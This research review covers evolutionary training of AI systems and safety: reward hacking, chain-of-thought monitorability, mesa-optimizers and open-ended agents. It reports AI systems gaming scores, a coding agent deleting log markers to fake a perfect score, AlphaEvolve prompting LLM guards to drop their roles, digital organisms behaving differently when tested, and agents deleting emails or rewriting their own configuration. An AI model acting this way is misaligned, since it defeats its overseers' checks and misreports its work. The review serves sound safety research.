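Developers can also learn what a model knows by asking it, if they can train it to report accurately on its own knowledge. Park, Meyerson and colleagues (2026) used ES for this in *Fine-Tuning Language Models to Know What They Know*. They asked each noisy copy a factual question and, in a separate conversation, whether it knew the answer. A copy scored 2 points for a right answer and a "yes", 0 for a wrong answer and a "yes", and 1 for a "no", whether its answer was right or wrong. If they had only rewarded copies for correctly reporting whether they knew the answer, a model could have done well by answering wrongly on purpose and always claiming ignorance.

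Park and colleagues measured self-knowledge with d′, which compares how often the model says "yes" to questions it gets right with how often it says "yes" to questions it gets wrong. A d′ of zero means the "yes" carries no information, and 1 indicates moderate ability. A 3-billion-weight Qwen model started at 0.29. The published figures imply that it said "yes" to about 23 per cent of the questions it got right and 15 per cent of those it got wrong. After ES, those shares rose to about 71 and 31 per cent, and d′ rose to 1.02. The four other open models started between 0.04 and 0.64 and finished between 0.89 and 0.94, close to the 0.94 of OpenAI's GPT 5.2. The gains carried over to other question sets and to languages other than English.

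Park and colleagues argue for ES on the grounds that backpropagation cannot compute a gradient across two separate conversations. That is true of an ordinary loss, which provides no gradient from one answer to the other. But RL could give both answers a shared reward and make both more probable, so ES is a convenient way to train for agreement, though not the only one. They do compare ES with RL and supervised fine-tuning.

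They also found that most of the improvement came from the small share of weights that had changed the most. ES alters nearly every weight, but a developer may be able to isolate the changes that matter by undoing the rest and testing the model again.

### Written reasoning when only the outcome counts

Many language models write out their reasoning before they answer, and safety researchers read it for signs of bad intent. In *Chain of Thought Monitorability*, Korbak, Balesni and colleagues (2025) called this a new but fragile opportunity and asked frontier developers to consider how their choices would affect it. In a later talk, *Chain of Thought Monitorability for AI Safety*, Korbak (2025) explained that this monitoring works because current models have to write down their steps to solve hard problems and struggle to hide information even when told to. It could stop working if the reasoning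 drifted away from plain English, if training put direct or indirect pressure on the reasoning, or if models began to reason in internal numbers instead of words.

Evolving prompts or code doesn't change the model's weights, so it cannot weaken the model's habit of writing out its reasoning. Applying evolution strategies (ES) to the weights could, but no published experiment measures how ES affects written reasoning. The nearest evidence comes from RL that scores only the final answer.

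Evidence is mixed on whether developers can tell what a model has learned from a reward by reading its reasoning. Xiong, Chen and Lakkaraju (2026), in *Monitorability as a Free Gift*, found that reasoning sometimes becomes more informative early in reward-based training, but that this depends on how varied the training data are and does not result from better performance. Yan and Hewitt (2026), in *Reward Misspecification Degrades Chain-of-Thought Monitorability*, tested flawed rewards. One task set a word limit but rewarded answers that exceeded it, and another rewarded programs that passed some tests and failed others. Models with 20 to 120 billion weights learned to game the reward in 87 per cent of their answers on average, while their reasoning still discussed the stated task. A monitor reading the reasoning flagged only 18 per cent of those episodes, although nothing in training had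 punished honest reasoning.

ES would probably have this problem too, because the cause was a reward that ignored the reasoning, and an ES score based on final answers also ignores it. ES may also add a risk of its own, that readable reasoning drifts at random because nothing in the score preserves it. However, ES kept the model's outputs closer to the original in Qiu and colleagues' test of short answers, though that test didn't examine reasoning.

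Yan and Hewitt's remedy looks as though it would transfer to ES, because it needs no gradients beyond those of the training itself. They showed a language model a range of scored answers, had it guess what the reward favoured, and put the guess into the prompt during training. The trained models then mentioned the real reward more openly, and the monitoring scores rose by 24 or 42 percentage points, depending on the measure. Researchers could also easily measure the effect of ES on monitorability by running the 13 evaluations in OpenAI's *Evaluating Chain of Thought Monitorability* on two copies of the same model, one tuned by ES and the other by RL.

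## How evolved systems have gamed their scores

Evolutionary searches were getting high scores in unintended ways long before anyone trained a language model by reinforcement learning (RL). Researchers usually fixed the problem and left it out of their papers, so the stories spread by word of mouth. *The Surprising Creativity of Digital Evolution* (Lehman, Clune and colleagues, 2018) contains 32 first-hand accounts, chosen from 90 submissions.

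### Falling creatures and empty lists

In 1994 Karl Sims evolved simulated creatures made of connected blocks, hoping that they would learn to walk. Each creature's fitness was its average speed over the ground during ten simulated seconds. Evolution produced tall, rigid creatures that fell over, and some added a somersault to travel further. Falling from a height was an easy way to score well because fitness depended only on speed, not on how a creature gained it. Sims solved the problem by letting each creature settle before the measurement began.

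Fixing a scoring rule can also open a new loophole. Peter Krcah evolved simulated creatures to jump, and first scored them by the greatest height their centre of gravity reached, which sometimes rewarded tall towers that never moved. He then scored them by how high the block that started lowest rose above the ground. Some of the new creatures scored nearly ten times as well, but they were long poles with a few large blocks on top that kicked off, toppled head first and swung their feet into the air without jumping.

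Programs can cheat more directly, because they often run on the same computer as their tests. GenProg, a system that repairs faulty software by evolution, scored each candidate by the number of tests it passed. For a faulty sorting program, the tests checked only that the output was in order, and GenProg produced a program that always returned an empty list, which counts as sorted. In another experiment, the evaluator compared each program's output with correct answers stored in files. One candidate deleted the files, and the evaluator then gave perfect scores to that candidate and to the rest of its generation.

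The closest case to cheating on a safety test comes from Charles Ofria's digital organisms, small programs that copy themselves and compete. To study how they cope with frequent mutations, Ofria tried to stop them from evolving to copy themselves faster. After every mutation, his system measured the mutant's copying speed in a separate test environment and removed the mutant if it was faster than its parent. Copying speeds held steady for a while, then rose anyway. The test environment always supplied the same inputs, and some organisms had evolved to stop copying when they received those inputs, so they passed the test and still copied quickly outside it.

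Ofria then gave the test the same random mix of inputs as the normal environment. Some organisms now performed their speed-boosting tasks only part of the time. An organism that did so half the time had an even chance of passing the test and could still gain speed afterwards. Ofria finally solved the problem by tracking copying speed along each line of descent and removing, during the run, any organism that would have outpaced its ancestors. The earlier test had removed only the fast copiers it could detect, so the ones it missed took over without any motive to deceive.

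Lehman and colleagues asked for surprises and picked the best ones, so their collection can't show how often such surprises happen. They think the most common cause is probably a gap between what experimenters meant to select and what they actually selected.

### Loopholes in mathematical evaluators

*Mathematical exploration and discovery at scale* reports the same behaviour in tests of AlphaEvolve on 67 mathematical problems and calls it a "cheating phenomenon".

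AlphaEvolve exploited numerical error in one problem, which asks how much a function can overlap with shifted copies of itself when only the shift with the least overlap counts. AlphaEvolve could propose any function, and the evaluator estimated the areas by adding up the function's values at a limited number of points. If a function jumps about wildly between those points, its computed area can be far from the true one. AlphaEvolve always ended up with a highly irregular function that exploited this error. Its scores were impossibly high, since mathematicians had already proved that no function can score above 0.411.

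The mathematicians say they would now limit the search to step functions, which stay at one height across each of a series of equal intervals. The area under a step function is the sum of each step's height times its width, so there is no sampling error to exploit. Searches limited this way improved the records on several related problems.

Other loopholes came from evaluators that checked a condition at only a few points when it had to hold everywhere. For example, a function that must never be negative can dip below zero between those points. On one problem, the team weighed a fast evaluator, which used rounded numbers and could let errors through, against a slower one that used exact fractions.

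A language model inside the evaluator creates a bigger loophole. In one experiment, AlphaEvolve evolved programs to identify a hidden function. For a penalty, a program could learn the function's value at a point. For a larger penalty, it could question a cheap language model that had been given the function and told never to reveal it. Early programs asked sensible questions, such as whether the function was periodic. Later ones worded their questions so that the model sometimes repeated the function, and the search then favoured programs that got this reply fastest. The team stopped this by accepting only "yes" or "no" and counting anything else as "yes", but the cheap model often answered wrongly, so the scores were still unreliable.

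A second experiment used a logic puzzle in which cheap language models played guards who answered according to fixed rules. AlphaEvolve soon found a strategy that in principle solves the puzzle every time, but it earned an average of $83 out of a possible $110 because the guards misunderstood its convoluted questions. The search tried clearer wordings and then messages that told the guards to drop their roles and tell the truth. One of these messages earned the full $110. AlphaEvolve's language model described the plan in its notes as an attack on the simulation.

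But an unexpected score is sometimes legitimate. On a problem about the roots of polynomials, AlphaEvolve's results disagreed with the answer that the mathematicians believed to be complete. The mathematicians had overlooked the consequences of requiring the roots to add up to zero. They proposed corrected inequalities, which another mathematician later proved.

### Agents that can reach their own evaluator

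A self-modifying agent may be able to edit the code that produces the evidence for its score. In Zhang and colleagues' Darwin Gödel Machine, coding agents rewrite their own code. The agents sometimes claimed to have used a tool when they had not, so the researchers ran a separate experiment to reduce these false reports. Their check relied on markers that the agent's own code wrote to its log. One modified agent removed the markers, despite an instruction to leave them alone. The check could then no longer detect false reports, so the agent got a perfect score without fixing the problem.

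The researchers could trace the trick because the system records each change to an agent's code. They also ran the agents under human oversight in a sandbox, an isolated environment that limited the damage the agents could do. The sandbox couldn't prevent the false score, because the check depended on code that the agents were allowed to change.

Ai, Liu and colleagues (2026), in *Where Autonomy Belongs*, studied how much control to give a coding agent during program evolution. They found that giving the agent freedom in writing the programs helped. Letting it direct the search as well lowered scores and raised costs, and letting it take part in the judging inflated the scores. An agent that can read the evaluator's fixed test cases can write a program that fits them but does worse on new cases than its score suggests.

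Ai and colleagues report that none of the rival systems they compared, including OpenEvolve, keeps the evaluator's code private, and that three of them tell their components to read it. They have an interest in this finding because they built a competing system, EvoTrias. EvoTrias tells the agent the objective, the constraints and what each measure means, but not how the evaluator computes the official score, and every prompt forbids the agent to look. Where the benchmark allows it, the evaluator also runs as a separate service, and software blocks attempts to read its files. The agent learns only whether its program was valid, how it scored, and some summary measures.

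Keeping the evaluator private also withholds useful feedback. Xu and colleagues found that a model repaired failing programs less often when it saw little more than a total score. GEPA depends on detailed feedback to improve prompts. EvoTrias partly makes up for the missing feedback by letting the agent build and test a program before submitting it.

### Selection and gradients on the same flawed rules

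RL exploits flawed scores at least as readily as evolutionary selection does. *Verifier Errors in RLVR* (2026) describes models trained with GRPO against a checker that accepted some wrong answers. After 20 rounds and 320 answers, the checker's acceptance rate had risen from 69.5 to 99.4 per cent, while the share of correct answers had fallen from 30.5 to 2.2 per cent. The same happened in all five repetitions. The experiment shows how quickly RL can amplify a hack but not how RL discovers one, because more than half of the accepted answers were already wrong at the start.

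Liu, Mou and colleagues (2026), in *Large Language Models Hack Rewards, and Society*, compared RL and evolution. They rebuilt 32 real regulations as simulations, leaving out later amendments that closed loopholes. A language model with about 30 billion weights proposed strategies for doing well under the rules, and a second model simulated the outcomes and scored them. Nobody told the first model to look for loopholes. Liu and colleagues counted how many of the historical loopholes each method found with the same number of attempts. In the evolutionary method, a language model combined and rewrote strategies as text while its weights stayed fixed.

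| Method | Known loopholes found (%) | Strategies that matched a known loophole (%) |
|---|---|---|
| RL on the weights | 61.3 | 90.9 |
| Independent sampling | 53.8 | 84.3 |
| Evolution of text | 53.4 | 78.7 |
| Repeated prompting | 42.8 | 79.3 |

Counting only the first strategy each method found, evolution was almost level with RL (43.4 against 44.4 per cent) and well ahead of independent sampling. By the end, however, it had found no more than sampling had. It also produced the most severe but least realistic strategies. Liu and colleagues attribute the lack of realism to invented details about how institutions work.

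RL's higher total does not show that evolution is safer, since a weaker optimiser finds fewer loopholes partly because it finds fewer solutions of any kind. The experiment also provides no evidence about evolution strategies (ES), which change the weights.

Biddulph and Carroll also found hacking under both prompt evolution and reinforcement learning (RL). In runs that encouraged the optimiser to look for hacks, evolving prompts generally raised the hacking rate and lowered the reward the designers intended. RL needed roughly 20 to 160 times as many calls to the model as prompt evolution before its scores levelled off.

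### Does ES hack less?

Qiu and colleagues argue that ES is inherently less prone to reward hacking than RL. They base this on a test in which they rewarded a 7-billion-weight Qwen model for short answers, whether or not the answers were right. Models trained with GRPO, an RL method, sometimes learned to reply with a few meaningless symbols, but models trained with ES did not.

The table shows the settings that earned an average reward above 0.85. Qiu and colleagues ran each setting four times and excluded models that hacked from the averages. The drift penalty penalizes KL divergence from the original model.

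| Method | Drift penalty | Average reward | Spread between runs | Any hacking? |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| GRPO | 0 | 0.867 | 0.054 | Yes |
| GRPO | 0.01 | 0.871 | 0.060 | Yes |
| GRPO | 0.0167 | 0.911 | 0.038 | No |
| GRPO | 0.0464 | 0.881 | 0.062 | No |
| ES, smaller noise | None | 0.889 | 0.004 | No |
| ES, larger noise | None | 0.919 | 0.008 | No |

One proposed reason is that the two methods add randomness in different places. GRPO samples every token at random, so it occasionally produces a nonsensical symbol, and if that symbol earns a high reward, training makes it more likely. ES adds random noise to copies of the model's weights, and each copy always chooses its most probable token. A symbol with a one in 10,000 chance of appearing in an answer will turn up in about 100 of a million sampled answers, but a noisy copy will produce it only if the noise has made it the most probable choice.

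Qiu and colleagues also point out that ES rewards a neighbourhood of weights. To use invented numbers, if a hack scores 1.0 in one noisy copy out of ten and the other nine score 0.5, the average is 0.55, so ES would favour honest short answers that score 0.85 in nearly every copy. But ES would favour a hack that survives the noise, because its average would be close to 1.0. The argument therefore covers only fragile hacks, and flattering the user or following a planted hint may not be fragile. Qiu and colleagues acknowledge that they lack direct evidence for their broader explanation, that noise in the weights smooths out a jagged reward.

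The test covered one task and one model. GRPO also did not hack once the drift penalty reached 0.0167, and at that setting it earned almost as much reward as the best ES runs. The practical advantage of ES was that it did not require a search for the right penalty, which probably differs from task to task. ES was also much more consistent between runs.

At least one counterexample comes from outside language models. Lehman and colleagues describe an evolution strategy, a type of evolutionary algorithm, that exploited a bug in the Atari game Q\*bert.

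Qiu and colleagues go further and suggest that models tuned by ES are more likely to keep the original model's ethical guardrails. The test of short answers didn't measure guardrails, and the forgetting that Abdi and colleagues found gives some reason to doubt the claim, because a narrow score leaves out guardrails too. An independent group could test the claim more convincingly by training the same model with ES and with RL on several rewards with known loopholes, such as Biddulph and Carroll's.

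### Safeguards that work under any optimiser

Some protections against hacking work with only one training method. For example, gradient routing needs a gradient, and deleting a hack from a prompt works only if the hack is in the prompt. Most of researchers' fixes to evolutionary searches changed the score or the evaluator, so they would work just as well for a system trained by gradients.

The most basic safeguard is to keep the evaluator out of the system's reach. This would have stopped GenProg's candidate from deleting the answer files and the Darwin Gödel Machine's agent from removing the markers. It doesn't help when the score leaves out something important, as with Sims's creatures, which gamed their scores without touching the evaluator.

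Hidden tests address a different problem. A system can do well on the cases that shaped it and badly on others. The mathematicians using AlphaEvolve asked it for a way to tile a square grid of any size, but tested its programs only on sizes that were perfect squares. One program was optimal for those sizes and erratic for others. Keeping the evaluator private is not enough to prevent this, because if a search submits 1,000 programs to it and keeps the best, the test cases have influenced the result even though no program has read them. Developers therefore need a separate set of cases that plays no part in selection, and Ofria's organisms show that these cases should resemble the conditions of real use.

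Developers can also use a fast evaluator during the search and a stricter one on the best candidates. In one set of experiments, the AlphaEvolve team checked polynomials at a modest number of points during the search and at more points afterwards. A flaw in the fast evaluator can still waste computation, but the strict one should catch the false result.

Closing loopholes one at a time is less reliable. Liu and colleagues added a rule against each loophole as soon as it appeared in training, but subtler ones kept appearing and training never stabilized. They also tried having models critique their own strategies and adding extra constraints during training, but these methods often closed only the shallow loopholes.

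People need to inspect the highest-scoring solutions, especially when a score is suspiciously good. In 1997 Robert Feldt evolved software to brake aircraft landing on a carrier, and almost perfect solutions appeared nearly at once. Feldt had expected a hard problem and suspected a fault in the simulator. The software had applied a force too large for the computer to store, so the number rolled over to zero, and the simulator scored the landing as perfectly gentle.

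## Whether selection would produce different goals from gradient descent

Sims's falling creatures exploited a badly chosen score. Training can also go wrong with a well-chosen score, because the score measures only behaviour, and systems with quite different goals can behave the same way.

*Risks from Learned Optimization in Advanced Machine Learning Systems* (Hubinger, van Merwijk and colleagues, 2019) gives the example of an agent rewarded for reaching doors in a maze. In training, every door is red. An agent that heads for doors and one that heads for red things earn the same reward, so training in these mazes cannot separate them. In a new maze with blue doors and red furniture, the second agent skilfully makes its way to the furniture instead of the doors.

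The main concern in "Risks from Learned Optimization" is trained systems, called mesa-optimizers, that search through possible plans and pick the one that does best by some internal standard. Most trained systems need not work this way. A bottle cap keeps water in because somebody designed it to, not because it has a goal. But a system that plans has a goal of its own, and that goal may match the training score only in the situations that training covered.

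The best-known example Hubinger and colleagues give is human evolution. Natural selection favoured genes that left more copies of themselves, and it produced brains that make plans. But few of those plans aim at spreading genes, and some people choose to have no children. Hubinger and colleagues call the comparison an evocative analogy and do not expect it to survive "intense scrutiny".

Their other argument for expecting planners needs no biology. They measure the effort of training in bits, where one bit is enough to halve the number of possible solutions. Suppose training has P bits to spend on N kinds of situation, each of which needs a different solution. It can tune the system separately for each kind, or spend f(x) bits on building a system that does x bits of searching for itself wherever it is. Each situation then receives:

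(P − f(x))/N + x

As an invented example, suppose training supplies 1,000 bits of optimisation and each bit of built-in search takes ten of them. If there are five kinds of situation, using all the bits for tuning gives each kind 200 bits, while using them all for search gives each 100. If there are 100 kinds, tuning gives each only 10 bits and search still gives 100, so varied environments favour systems with built-in search. The argument applies to gradient descent as well as genetic algorithms, since both improve a system in small steps according to its score. It is theoretical, and Hubinger and colleagues ran no experiments.

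### Why human evolution is a poor model of training

Steven Byrnes, who studies the safety of brain-like AI, objects that natural selection did not write the contents of an adult mind. Byrnes (2021) points out in *Against evolution as an analogy for how humans will create AGI* (artificial general intelligence) that the human genome holds less than a gigabyte, while the neocortex has over 100 trillion synapses. Synapses don't each store a separate fact, but the gap is so large that people must learn almost everything they know during their lives. In the comparison Byrnes prefers, engineers take the place of evolution, the genome corresponds to the training code they write, a person's lifetime to the training run, and the adult to the trained model.

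Gradient descent also acts directly on the weights that produce a model's behaviour, whereas natural selection could change a brain only through genes. Natural selection could hardly have given people a desire to spread their genes as such, because no ancestral human knew that genes existed. But a language model is trained on a great deal of text about what people want before anyone scores its answers.

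Pope (2023), in *Evolution provides no evidence for the sharp left turn*, adds that ancestral and modern humans are two separate training runs, not one system that trained in one environment and then moved to another. Someone who grows up with contraception learns from a world that contains it. The difference between ancestral and modern humans is therefore weak evidence of how one trained model will behave when its inputs change.

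The "sharp left turn" is the idea that an AI's abilities might suddenly outrun the process that trained it, as human abilities outran evolution. Pope attributes the human case to the loss, before culture, of nearly everything a brain had learned when its owner died. At two updates a second, a brain makes about 1.2 billion updates in 20 years. If culture saved even one part in 10,000 of that learning, knowledge would still grow about 100,000 times faster than genes could change. To repeat this, a developer would have to build an inner learner whose own objective leaves out human values, give it about a billion times as much optimisation as the outer process, and let it run without intervening. Pope thinks no sensible developer would do so.

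*The Evolution Argument Sucks* raises another objection, that evolution has no goals for anyone to be misaligned with. This is true, but the essay concedes that treating genetic fitness as a loss function easily fixes the problem.

The critics make a good case against using humans to predict how far an AI's goals will stray. Their case doesn't affect the maze example, which involves no genes. Byrnes expects very difficult problems of this kind whichever comparison is right. His later *A Lens on the Sharp Left Turn* replaces evolution with an imaginary designer called Ev, who sets up humanity's starting conditions and then goes away for 100,000 years. In this version, Ev's absence matters more than how closely natural selection resembles training.

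### What changes if training becomes evolutionary

These objections rest on differences between evolution and gradient training, so they might no longer apply if developers trained their systems by evolution. Some forms of evolutionary training would weaken them much more than others.

| Form of evolution | Does a small "genome" build the system? | Where does most of the learning happen? |
|---|---|---|
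| ES on a pretrained model | No, ES changes every weight | In pretraining, by gradient descent |
| Evolved code around a fixed model | The code is small, but the weights stay the same | In earlier training, by gradient descent |
| Evolved training code | Yes | In each training run, by gradient descent |
| Networks evolved from scratch | Only with an indirect encoding, such as HyperNEAT's | In the evolutionary search, unless the networks also learn during their lives |

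The objections hold up almost completely for ES on a pretrained model. On average, the ES update follows the gradient of the score, and gradient descent on text has already shaped most of what the model knows and how it behaves. Pope argues that current models get their values mainly from their training data, and that swapping one gradient optimiser for another would barely affect how nice a model is. Switching to ES is a bigger change, because the random drift that Abdi and colleagues blamed for forgetting might also weaken a model's restraint. That is an inference, since they measured a skill and not a goal. A direct test would train copies of one model by ES and by reinforcement learning on a task like the maze, where two goals earn equal reward, and then put both in a setting where the goals conflict.

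When evolution changes only the code and prompts around a fixed model, it cannot put a new goal into the weights. It can still change what the whole system pursues, because the prompt contains the model's instructions and selection keeps whichever prompt scores best. People can at least read those instructions.

When evolution is applied to the code that trains a model, it takes the role that Byrnes gave to engineers. Recursive's system did this in tests on small language models. Each new version of the code shapes a new learner, much as a genome does. Still, this falls far short of Pope's second condition. A short training run makes perhaps a few thousand updates for each change to the code, and even the largest runs make far fewer than a billion. People can also inspect the code between runs.

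The objections are weakest for networks evolved from scratch. HyperNEAT evolves small networks that work much like genomes, generating the weights of much larger networks. Hubinger and colleagues call this kind of bottleneck an information funnel. They think a funnel might favour planners, because it rewards compact solutions and a general search method takes less space to specify than a long list of answers. Ordinary deep learning has no such funnel because it sets the weights directly, though they suggest one could return in architecture search. If the evolved networks also learned during their lifetimes, the process would closely resemble human evolution.

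That route is also the least practical. Byrnes expects that an early system of this kind would need weeks or months to learn about the world before anyone could judge it. If each generation took a month, ten years would allow 120 generations. Picking the best of 1,000 candidates provides about ten bits of information, since ten halvings reduce 1,000 to about one, so the decade would provide about 1,200 bits, or 150 bytes. Byrnes concludes that a search this slow could tune a learning algorithm that people had designed but could not invent one. Developers are therefore least likely to build the systems that fit the analogy best, at least at the scale where those systems' goals would matter most.

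### Control against creativity

Open-ended search raises a different difficulty, because there may be no fixed goal for the system to match. *Open Questions in Creating Safe Open-ended AI* (Ecoffet, Clune and Lehman, 2020) distinguishes between what the experimenter hopes for, what the algorithm rewards, and what the resulting agents pursue. Ordinary training usually rewards what the experimenter hopes for directly, whereas the reward in open-ended search is a guess about which pressures will eventually produce something worthwhile. For example, an experimenter might reward survival, as natural selection did, in the hope that general intelligence will eventually evolve.

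The designer of an open-ended system is more like the regulator of an economy than the engineer of a product. Ecoffet and colleagues imagine one society where scientists study whatever they like and publish everything, and another where a central agency controls their research. The first society would probably invent more, including weapons nobody should have. Ecoffet and colleagues don't claim to know how to get the other inventions without the weapons.

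Ecoffet and colleagues also question whether a gap between reward and goal is always bad. Most alignment research treats such a gap as a fault. But love, justice and art would look inefficient to a society that cared only about reproduction, and people have them because human desires diverged from genetic fitness. This example is reassuring only if other evolved agents would depart from their rewards in ways people welcome, and a very capable agent might pursue something pointless instead. Ecoffet and colleagues suggest that convergence on good values would be more likely if moral truths exist and reasoning can discover them, which philosophers dispute.

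The goals that selection produces depend partly on what it rewards. *The Selfish Machine* raises the worry that natural selection is ruthlessly competitive and produces cooperation only under specific conditions, so its products may be selfish and hungry for power. This worry applies most to worlds like Tierra, where programs only have to survive and copy themselves. A developer who scores candidates on how helpful they are is closer to an animal breeder, and breeders produced tame foxes in only 30 generations. Interventions in whole ecosystems have gone worse. Australians released cane toads to control a pest, but the toads did great ecological damage without solving the pest problem. Ecoffet and colleagues cite both kinds of case as evidence about control.

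They propose experiments but report none. One is to stop an open-ended run partway, restart several copies with different random seeds, and see how far the results diverge. Another is to use MAP-Elites to try to fill certain cells of the grid with good solutions without ever discovering good solutions for a list of forbidden cells. Success would show that developers can steer such a search away from dangerous inventions, at least those they can list beforehand.

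### A safety check that expires

Sheth, Wehner and colleagues (2026), in *Safety Must Precede the Deployment of Open-Ended AI Agents*, argue that developers of open-ended systems have to align a process, since there is no fixed objective to check. They express this with an observer who estimates the harm that future products would do. If the observer accepts any product with expected harm below 5, the next product may pass with an estimate of 2, while one made 50 rounds later has an estimate of 9. Approving the first product was correct, but it does not show that later products will be acceptable.

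Sheth and colleagues rely on DeepMind's definition of open-endedness, in which later products are always harder to predict. Products can become harder to predict without becoming more harmful, as with a stream of ever stranger music, and Sheth and colleagues accept that their result needs a separate assumption about harm. The definition also requires that an observer who keeps watching gets better at predicting what comes next, which is a reason to repeat the checks throughout a run.

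Their cases come from reports about OpenClaw, a program that lets language models act on a user's behalf. One agent began deleting a user's emails after its software compressed a long record of its work and lost the instruction to ask first. Another set up a nightly job that added instructions to its own configuration file, and nobody noticed the change in its behaviour for two weeks. These are single incidents rather than experiments, and neither involved evolutionary selection. The first shows only that an agent can lose a safety instruction without anyone removing it on purpose. The second is closer to the worry, because the agent was rewriting text that was supposed to guide it.

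### Safety lost between generations

In their September 2026 survey, Gong and colleagues classify what can go wrong when a system builds on its own earlier changes. Its priorities can shift, and mistakes can lead to further mistakes. Its memory can fill with false or hostile information, and a safety rule can weaken while performance improves. The evaluator may be biased or change its standards. Later systems can inherit unsafe habits.

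The survey reports no measurements of its own, and much of the evidence it cites concerns a single round of training. Fine-tuning can weaken a model's safety behaviour even when the training data look harmless. Some backdoors (hidden behaviours set off by a trigger) have survived later safety training. In some reinforcement learning experiments, models that learned reward hacking went on to misbehave in other ways. Gong and colleagues acknowledge that such results do not by themselves show drift over many updates. They also cite newer studies of unsafe drift in the memories and skills that agents store, which are closer to the evolutionary case.

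Small risks could add up over a long line of descent. Suppose each accepted change has a 2 per cent chance of permanently breaking a safety property. After 80 changes, the chance that the property has broken is about 80 per cent. If a check between rounds catches nine in ten of these failures, the chance falls to about 15 per cent.

Selection can raise or lower the risk in each round, and Gong and colleagues propose a way to measure its effect:

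shift in risk = average risk of the candidates selected − average risk of the candidates proposed

In an illustration, one candidate takes harmful actions 10 per cent of the time and another 30 per cent, for an average of 20. An evaluator that always picks the second, perhaps because it finishes tasks faster, raises the rate 10 percentage points above that average, and one that always picks the first lowers it by 10. Developers can make this calculation only if they keep and test the candidates they reject. Many evolutionary systems already store their candidates, so they could do this with little extra effort.

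The main reply to all these worries also relies on stored candidates. An evolutionary search produces distinct candidates that people can examine before any becomes a parent, whereas natural selection had no reviewer. Gong and colleagues recommend testing each change away from the live system and having someone other than its proposer decide whether to approve it. If a fault appears later, developers can trace the affected descendants and return to an earlier ancestor, or often continue from another line of descent in the archive. A developer who takes these steps does not meet Pope's third condition, that nobody intervenes.

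People cannot review everything, however. Sheth and colleagues suggest filtering what passes to the next round, with inexpensive automatic monitors reading everything and sending doubtful cases to more capable reviewers. But even careful reviewers find complex products hard to judge. A check that decides which candidates survive also becomes part of the selection, and Ofria's digital organisms evolved to pass such a check while copying themselves quickly when they were not being tested.

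Tests that aren't used to choose parents also help here, if developers use them only to halt a run. If developers restart from an earlier ancestor after a failed test, the tests still have some influence on selection, but each pass or fail provides at most one bit of information, far less than ranking every candidate in every round.
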